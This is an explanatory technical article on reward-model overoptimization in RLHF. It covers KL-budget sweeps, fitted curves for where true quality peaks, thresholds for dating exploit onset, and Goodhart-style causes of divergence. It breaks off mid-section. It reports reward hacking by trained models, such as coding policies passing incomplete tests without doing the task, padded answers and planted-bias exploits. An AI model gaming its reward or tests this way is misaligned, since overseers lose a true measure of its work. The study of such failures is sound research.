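# Sweeping the KL budget against a reward model: when exploits appear, in what order, and how far runs differ

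## What is being swept, and what counts as the appearance of an exploit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the score tends to keep rising, but the answers improve for a while and then get worse, because the language model has drifted towards answers that the reward model overrates.

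Researchers let the language model move different distances from its starting point and record, at each distance, how good its answers are and what they look like. They measure distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so varying the allowed distance is a sweep of the KL budget. The policy is the model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model from which optimization starts.

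### Training a reward model

Labelers see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. To connect these numbers to the labelers' choices, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as a popular choice for this phase of RLHF:

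P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

If A scores 1 higher than B, labelers should pick A about 73% of the time; if it scores 3 higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Only the differences between scores matter here, because comparisons can't identify anything else about the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the zero on a chart's reward axis is a convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), whose experiments set the pattern for most later sweeps, shifts each reward model so that the starting policy scores 0 on average.

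The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people care about, and it can be wrong for fairly ordinary reasons. One is that labelers disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the network may be unable to fit the preferences, or may overfit the sample it was trained on. The errors that matter most for a sweep are on responses unlike those in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, even in answers far longer than any a labeler judged.

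Detecting such an error requires a second measure, the gold reward, which stands in for true quality. A sweep needs a great many measurements and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues use a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labels the training pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, are trained on those labels to serve as proxies. The sweep therefore doesn't measure any gap between the large model's preferences and what people want.

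### KL divergence

For a single prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over y of π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

To estimate the KL divergence for a prompt, researchers draw many responses from the policy, calculate how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. They then average over prompts. The result is measured in nats.

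Suppose there are only two possible responses, one plain and one flattering, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that flatters 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. A policy that always flatters has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this example.

Making the flattering response more common takes much more KL if it starts out rare. From a starting probability of 1%, raising it to 50% takes 1.6 nats and making it universal takes ln 100, or 4.6 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the general rule that keeping only the samples in some set produces a KL divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. If the policy changed in no other way, ten nats would be enough for it to always show a behaviour that the reference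 policy shows once in 22,000 responses.

Ten nats can also look small. A response's KL is the sum of the contributions of its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model emits), so ten nats over a 200-token answer is an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token, or a shift of roughly 5% in each token's probability.

### The penalized objective and its solution

RLHF does not usually maximize the proxy reward alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

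maximize (expected proxy reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure from the reference policy has to earn. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues both derive:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response starts from its reference probability, and a factor exponential in its reward scales that probability up or down relative to the others. Take the two equally likely responses again and let the reward model give the flattering one 1 and the plain one 0. With β = 1 the optimal policy flatters 73% of the time, at 0.11 nats. With β = 0.5 it flatters 88% of the time, at 0.33 nats, and with β = 0.1 it practically always does, at 0.69.

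The exponential factor is the same whether or not a response's reward is correct. Overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This is the simplest reason to expect a reward model's errors to matter little near the reference policy and a great deal far from it.

Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and also preserves variety. Even a flawless reward model would leave the need to preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among tied responses. So a policy that has lost its variety has not necessarily found an exploit.

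### Three ways to spend more KL

The most direct way to sweep the KL budget is to keep training. Classic RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, KL rose throughout training, and without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Saving the policy at intervals therefore gives a series of points at increasing KL from a single run.

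Another way is to lower β and train again. A smaller β moves the exact solution further from the reference policy, so runs with different values of β also cover a range of distances. But PPO only approximates the exact solution, and a run that stops early may fall well short of the distance its β allows.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the policy at all. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n spends more KL, and the standard formula for how much is

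KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from each response's rank u, the share of reference samples that score below it. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density of u is n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio in the definition of KL is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | True KL with two equally likely responses (nats) |
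|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

In best-of-n sampling, KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats and a thousand give about 5.9, while reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000. This is why OpenAI recommends the method only for small amounts of optimization.

The last column comes from an example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proved that the formula is an upper bound and that earlier papers were wrong to treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that no two samples tie. With only two possible responses, ties are constant and the true KL can never exceed ln 2. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually the case for long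 free-form answers but often not for one-word answers.

Policies with the same KL can differ. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very few nats of KL.

### The peak and the onset

An exploit is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising true quality, such as padding an answer for a reward model that overrates length. The onset of an exploit is the KL, or the training step, at which it first reaches a stated frequency. Onset is easy to confuse with the peak, which is the KL at which average gold reward is highest. Overoptimization is the region past the peak, where proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls. A sweep has one peak for a given gold measure but can have a separate onset for each exploit,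 and any of these onsets can occur before, at or after the peak.

An exploit's onset can come before gold reward starts to fall because the average includes both answers that show the exploit and answers that don't. Suppose the exploit is padding. At 2 nats, no answer contains padding and the mean gold reward is 0.5. At 4 nats, 30% of answers contain padding and score 0.6, while the other 70% have improved to 0.9, so the mean has risen to 0.81.

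The reverse order occurs in real training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on a programmatic reward, the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, rather than a learned reward model. The pass rate on the complete suite, their gold reward, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. They define outright cheating as passing at least 80% of the incomplete tests and under 10% of the complete ones, and its onset came at about step 164. Between the peak and that onset, the model wrote more and more programs that satisfied the incomplete tests but only part of the full task. Dating the cheating by the fall in gold reward would therefore place it about sixty steps too early.

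However, those sixty steps depend on a threshold. Beigi and colleagues count an onset when the cheating rate is at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. In it, one exploit's frequency at a given KL is 1/(1 + exp(8 − KL)), an S-shaped curve that passes one half at 8 nats, and gold reward peaks at 6 nats. A second exploit has the same midpoint but rises five times as steeply.

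| Threshold | Onset, gradual exploit (nats) | Onset, sharp exploit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of responses | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 25% of responses | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 50% of responses | 8.0 | 8.0 |

On the same data and with the same policy, the gradual exploit appears about two nats before the peak if the threshold is 2%, and two nats after it if the threshold is 50%. The choice of threshold hardly matters for the sharp exploit. The order of the two exploits also depends on the threshold, with the gradual one first at 2% and 25% and a tie at 50%.

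Published thresholds do vary this widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies how to predict onsets in coding tasks, again with a programmatic reward. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts (responses sampled during training) contain the exploit. If a run never reaches that threshold, it uses the last training step as the onset, so an average that includes such runs depends partly on when training stopped.

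Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of threshold changes the measured onset of an exploit. Their reward came from a prompted language model acting as judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted bias, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons. They counted an exploit as present when both the average gap between the reward with and without the bonus and the share of top-scoring responses showing the planted behaviour reached set minimums. They tried twelve pairs of minimums on the same runs, with shares between 15% and 30%. The onset of one exploit, a stock closing phrase in health advice, ranged only from step 91 to step 95, while the onset of another, a rigid three-part format, ranged from step 301 to step 443. They report the most common of the twelve values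 along with the full range, which seems right for any exploit that spreads gradually.

A very low threshold is also a problem, because the reference policy may already show the behaviour occasionally. In the same study, one of the planted exploits was a preference for certain words, and some of those words appeared in ordinary answers before any exploiting began.

Which event to watch depends on what the sweep is for. One use is to find a safe budget. Gao and colleagues cite predicting "how much a learned model can be safely optimized against" as a reason for their work. The peak is the natural marker for this use, although a developer who cannot tolerate a particular exploit at all would also want its onset at a low threshold, which may call for a smaller budget. The other use is to find the reward model's errors by optimizing against it until they show. Such a sweep has to run well past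 the peak, and somebody has to read the responses, because a falling gold reward curve doesn't show which behaviour is causing the fall.

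## How does true quality change as the KL budget grows, and where does it peak?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early sweep in which people judged the results. The team trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, running PPO with a range of KL coefficients against one reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. With light optimization, labelers liked the policy's summaries better than before. With more optimization, their preference for the policy's summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

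The sweep included a policy with a very large KL of 250 nats, or roughly 5 nats per token, since the task called for summaries of under 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues describe its summaries as long, low in quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", though still true to the rough gist of the post.

The policies trained against this reward model reached a KL of 3.8 nats with a KL coefficient of β = 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05. Halving β multiplied the KL by five, which is a good reason to plot quality against the KL a policy reached rather than against β.

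Quality can also peak and then fall when the reward is a fixed formula instead of a learned model. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues could trace such a curve much more finely because they used a large gold model in place of labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the main PPO runs had no KL penalty. They rescaled gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation of gold reward.

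Gao and colleagues found that the curves look simplest when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R as the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, they fitted

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a governs the initial rise, and the term with b eventually makes the curve fall.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The RL formula had no such blind test. They picked it from several candidates by how well each fitted and extrapolated. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably fails there. They never found a satisfactory formula for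 the proxy reward. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line doesn't extrapolate well.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold score rose, fell and rose again, and the gold model ended up scoring a wrong answer higher than the right one.

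### Locating the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). A caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b) as the maximum score. For RL, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The coefficients in this example are invented:

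| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.0, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| d at the peak | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 4 | 55 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| KL when d is 20% too low or too high (nats) | 2.6 or 5.8 | 35 or 79 |
| Share of the gain lost by such a miss | 4% | about 2% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone (nats) | 16 | 403 |

Both peaks are remarkably flat. If d* is the peak's position and R* its height, the best-of-n formula can be rewritten as

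R = R* · [1 − (d/d* − 1)²]

so missing d* by 20% in either direction costs 0.2², or 4%, of the gain. In the example, any n between about 35 and 860 keeps at least 96% of what the best n would give.

A sweep with a few percent of measurement noise therefore can't locate the peak precisely. The decline also becomes visible only well past the peak. In the best-of-n example, average quality peaks at 4 nats but doesn't lose a tenth of its gain until 6.9. Stopping 20% short of the peak loses no more quality than overshooting it by 20%, and overshooting leaves more room for exploits, so I expect most developers to prefer the smaller budget.

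Another problem with the RL formula is that the KL at which it peaks depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b in the example by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 nats to 106. Predicting the peak from the early part of a run would require very accurate estimates of both coefficients.

For best-of-n there is also an exact condition that needs no fitted curve. Let u again be a response's proxy rank, the share of reference samples that score below it, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that rank. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that gold reward peaks at the n for which

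∫ g(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The average of ln u among best-of-n winners is −1/n, so this condition is equivalent to zero covariance between gold reward and ln u among the winners. Raising n therefore stops helping once a higher proxy rank no longer correlates with better quality among the responses best-of-n already chooses. The reward model may still judge ordinary responses well.

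### How reward model size, data and policy size move the curve

Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data fixed and varied the size of the reward model. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the RL runs, a single value of a worked for every size, so only b changed, falling as the reward model grew. By the formula for the peak, a smaller b with the same a moves the peak to a larger d and also makes it higher, as long as the peak lies beyond d = 1.

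More preference data also helped, although a and b followed less regular trends with data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing, which gives a loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, but the paper mentions that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this.

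A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

A larger reward model also helps with newer models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge had been trained to pick the better of two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold measure. The policies learned by online DPO, a version of direct preference optimization in which the judge keeps labeling fresh pairs of the policy's outputs.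 The highest gold rating rose with the size of both the judge and the policy. Judges larger than the policy still brought improvements, though the effect of size was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Those reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, yet policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one case the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by training step 460. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. The newer result suggests that test accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimization, though the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. Raychev and colleagues plot ratings against training steps, so their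 curves don't give a peak in nats.

### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of min(log M, K).

The law comes from a stylized model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool admissible as answers. The developer has M comparisons between responses from the pool, collected without knowing which prompt will come up. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then do better than

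gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the budget, it starts from the fact that the reference policy in this model chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice is a random normal draw. A standard inequality restricts how far a policy at KL divergence K can shift the average of such a draw. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

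The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So with normally distributed rewards, no method can gain more than √2 standard deviations per unit of d. Gao's RL formula must therefore fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which on average exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

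Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and choose using the resulting ranking. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is about σ√(2·min[K, ln(p√(2M))]). Because ln √M is half of ln M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same holds for large M when the label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

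If p is close to 1 and data is the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold measure and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain. They got similar results with the exact solution to the penalized objective, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

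For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence for some kind of logarithmic growth but much weaker evidence for the square root, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M and its square root are so nearly proportional that data from ten trained models can barely distinguish them. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted very slightly better.

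The experiment leaves much of the law untested. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak against M but did not check whether its position in KL moves with log M. The position should move if Gao's best-of-n formula holds and a stays constant as data grows, because the gain at the peak is then a·d/2. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may not carry over to adding comparisons on the same prompts. They also trained no policies and used no human labels. The logarithmic growth does seem to hold even when one of the model's assumptions fails, since the gold scores on the prompts they examined were clearly not normally distributed.

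### Plateau or decline?

In both Gao's curve and Aouad and colleagues' law, gain grows with the square root of KL early in a best-of-n sweep, then stops growing at a point that depends on the quality of the proxy. Past that point, gold reward falls without limit in Gao's formulas, while the gain in Aouad and colleagues' law, √min(log M, K), stays flat.

The plateau comes from the theory's assumption that each response's proxy reward is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, which is the best estimate possible from the data. A policy's expected gold reward then always equals its expected proxy reward. Increasing K only widens the choice of policies, so the optimal policy's expected proxy reward can't fall, and neither can its expected gold reward. With a trained reward model, gold reward can fall, because the model can give high scores to responses that its training data give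 no information about.

The upper bound is compatible with a decline in true quality. It limits what the best policy can gain, and a policy that optimizes a flawed proxy may do far worse. I read the bound as a limit on how high the peak can be, and Gao's curve as a description of what happens within that limit when a policy is optimized against a real reward model.

Some sweeps show no decline over the range they cover. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated annotators with language models, best-of-n win rates kept rising with n when the training labels had no added noise. The lowest noise level tested that produced a fall was flipping 25% of the labels. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because gold reward also fell in Gao's experiments, where the labels had none. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes another way quality can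 decline. When wrong answers have lower proxy scores on average than correct ones but a wider spread, best-of-n selects wrong answers at large n.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. But p is a theoretical quantity that a developer can't determine from a dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithms in the achievable gain and the upper bound are 6.7 and 13.3 nats if p = 1, but 2.0 and 8.7 nats if p = 0.01.

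The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. With ten times as much preference data, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, and with twice as much, by about 0.7. These figures apply to best-of-n and to the exact solution of the penalized objective. With PPO, the same gain takes far more KL, so the increments would need recalibrating.

### Retraining the reward model along the way

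Developers often don't keep one reward model for the whole of training. They collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues derived what their RL formula would predict for this. Split a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. If every stage follows the original curve, it gains (d/k)·(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the k stages together gain

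R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

This is b·d·ln k more than a single run over the same distance. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances in d add up. Taken literally, it implies that k rounds, each stopped at its peak, give k times the gain of one. In the RL example above, four rounds would improve gold reward by about six standard deviations. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

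Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They didn't fit the formula, but their results are relevant to both assumptions. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original reference model. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. But improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

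That pattern doesn't match the formula's explanation of why repetition helps. Distances don't add up across rounds when each round restarts from the reference policy, so the improvement had to come from better reward models, meaning a change in a or b. Continuing from the previous round's policy, the method closest to the formula, did worst. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the loss of variety in the policy's responses. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady improvement, but it did not recover runs that had already overoptimized badly.

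*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar levelling-off in summarization. In a single-seed experiment, the gold win rate rose as the number of rounds increased to five, but seemed to saturate at the fifth.

These results are not quite a fair test of Gao's formula, because Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in every round. That was long enough for the first round to go far past its peak, and the next round then had to recover. The formula most favours short stages that end before gold reward falls, so a fair test would have to stop each round before that point.

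## Why does the proxy part from true quality at a particular budget?

The fitted curves show where gold reward peaks but not why. For the exact solution of the penalized objective, gold reward rises while gold and proxy scores are positively correlated among the policy's own responses, and it peaks where that correlation reaches zero.

### The covariance condition

Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. For one prompt, the exact solution is

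π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ)

a form known as exponential tilting. When λ grows slightly, the log-probability of response y changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's current mean proxy reward. Responses that score above the policy's average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If g(y) is the gold reward of y, the mean gold reward changes at the rate

d(mean gold)/dλ = sum over y of π_λ(y) · g(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(g, r)

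with the covariance taken over the current policy's responses. Putting r in place of g shows that the mean proxy reward changes at the rate Var(r), which is never negative. So wherever Cov(g, r) is zero or negative, proxy reward can keep rising while true value stalls or falls, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out.

The KL divergence of the exact solution is λ·r̄ − ln Z(λ), and its derivative is λ·Var(r). Dividing one rate by the other gives the return on each extra nat:

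d(mean gold)/d(KL) = β · Cov(g, r)/Var(r)

The fraction is the slope of a regression of gold reward on proxy reward. An extra nat of KL raises proxy reward by β units and gold reward by β times that slope.

Near the reference policy, these formulas reduce to gain ≈ √2·ρ·σ·d, where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy scores among reference responses, σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, and d is again the square root of KL. Gao's best-of-n formula is also linear in d at the start. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the reward model's errors matter little in this region. For small λ, the policy tilted by the proxy differs from the one tilted by the gold reward by only about λ²/2 times the variance of the error, in nats.

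With many prompts, the average within-prompt covariance between the proxy and true rewards must reach zero at the peak. A scatter plot that pools all prompts can hide this, because both rewards may be higher on easy prompts, which would keep the pooled correlation positive after the peak.

The condition is a mathematical identity, so no experiment can refute it for the exact solution, but a trained policy may depart from that solution. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the exact solution. At β = 0.05, a run that falls 0.05 short of the maximum is therefore one nat from the exact solution.

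### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Plain answers make up 70% of the reference policy's responses, with proxy and gold rewards of 0. Careful answers make up 29%, with proxy and gold rewards of 1. Padded answers make up 1%, with a proxy reward of 2 but a gold reward of −1.

| β | KL (nats) | Plain | Careful | Padded | Mean gold | Correlation of gold and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
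| no optimization | 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.63 | 0.41 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.47 | −0.31 |
| 0.33 | 1.59 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 0.17 | −0.78 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At first, most of the variation in proxy reward is between plain and careful answers, which the model ranks correctly. Once plain answers are scarce, most of the variation is between careful and padded answers, which it ranks incorrectly. A test on the reference policy's responses would give little warning, because the model correctly ranks 95% of pairs in which the two answers are of different kinds.

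*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* converts proxy scores to ranks, then applies the condition to soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). The paper also proves that, for a broad class of methods including exponential tilting, mean gold reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

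The theorem is too broad as stated because it covers any bounded gold reward. If the example included a fourth kind of response, which the reference policy gives once in ten million times and which has a proxy reward of 4 and a gold reward of 2, mean gold reward would rise, fall, and rise again towards 2 as β shrinks. For the exact solution, mean gold reward is certain to have a single peak if the average gold reward at a given proxy reward rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. A sweep that stops soon after the first decline can't rule out a later recovery, though a recovery shouldn't be relied on.

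The same paper tested how little error is enough to produce a peak in gold reward. The team built an artificial proxy for 60,000 responses to one prompt. It agreed with the gold reward except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. With the reversal confined to the top 5%, the best choice of λ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. One would expect the reversal to matter at about that n, since the highest-scoring of 50 responses falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

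In a second experiment, the team trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward peaked, they could find the peak. Some proxies conflicted with the gold reward from the start, so their best budget was zero. The procedure needs gold scores for a calibration sample that includes the responses that make the proxy and gold reward diverge. In the example above, a sample of 100 reference responses would contain no padded answers 37% of the time.

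### Noise and extrapolation

To discuss why the correlation changes sign, Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways Goodhart's law operates. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward g plus an independent error z. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky errors. If g is normally distributed and z is normal too, Gao and colleagues show that responses with proxy reward r have an average gold reward of

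E[g | r] = E[g] + (r − E[g] − E[z]) · Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(z))

The formula for the share of a proxy gain that is real has also been proved to hold approximately when the noise z is confined to a narrow range. If signal and noise have equal variance, half of any increase in proxy reward is real. The share is always positive, so noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the gain but can't make expected gold reward fall as proxy reward rises.

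When the exact solution exists, independent error can't make gold reward fall at any β, whatever the shape of the error's distribution. Because exp(λ(g + z)) is exp(λg) times exp(λz), tilting reweights gold reward and error separately and leaves them independent. The covariance of gold and proxy is then the variance of gold, which can't be negative. In the normal case, this covariance is constant and the gain is √2·ρ·σ·d, which is linear in d at every distance.

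A decline under the exact solution therefore requires errors that depend on quality. One source is extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the reward model's training data, such as longer answers being better, fails outside it. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the declines they observed. They think the coefficient a in their curves reflects noise and b mostly reflects extrapolation failures, which fits their finding that b shrinks as reward models grow.

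The taxonomy has two other types. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality only because the two share a cause. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like noise in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

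### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument about independent error assumed that the exact solution exists. It doesn't if proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normalizing constant Z(λ) is then infinite for every positive λ.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that in this case a policy can reach any mean proxy reward at as small a KL as one likes. The construction picks a high score t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

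(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(r > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. In the table, c is 10, and the two invented tails show the difference:

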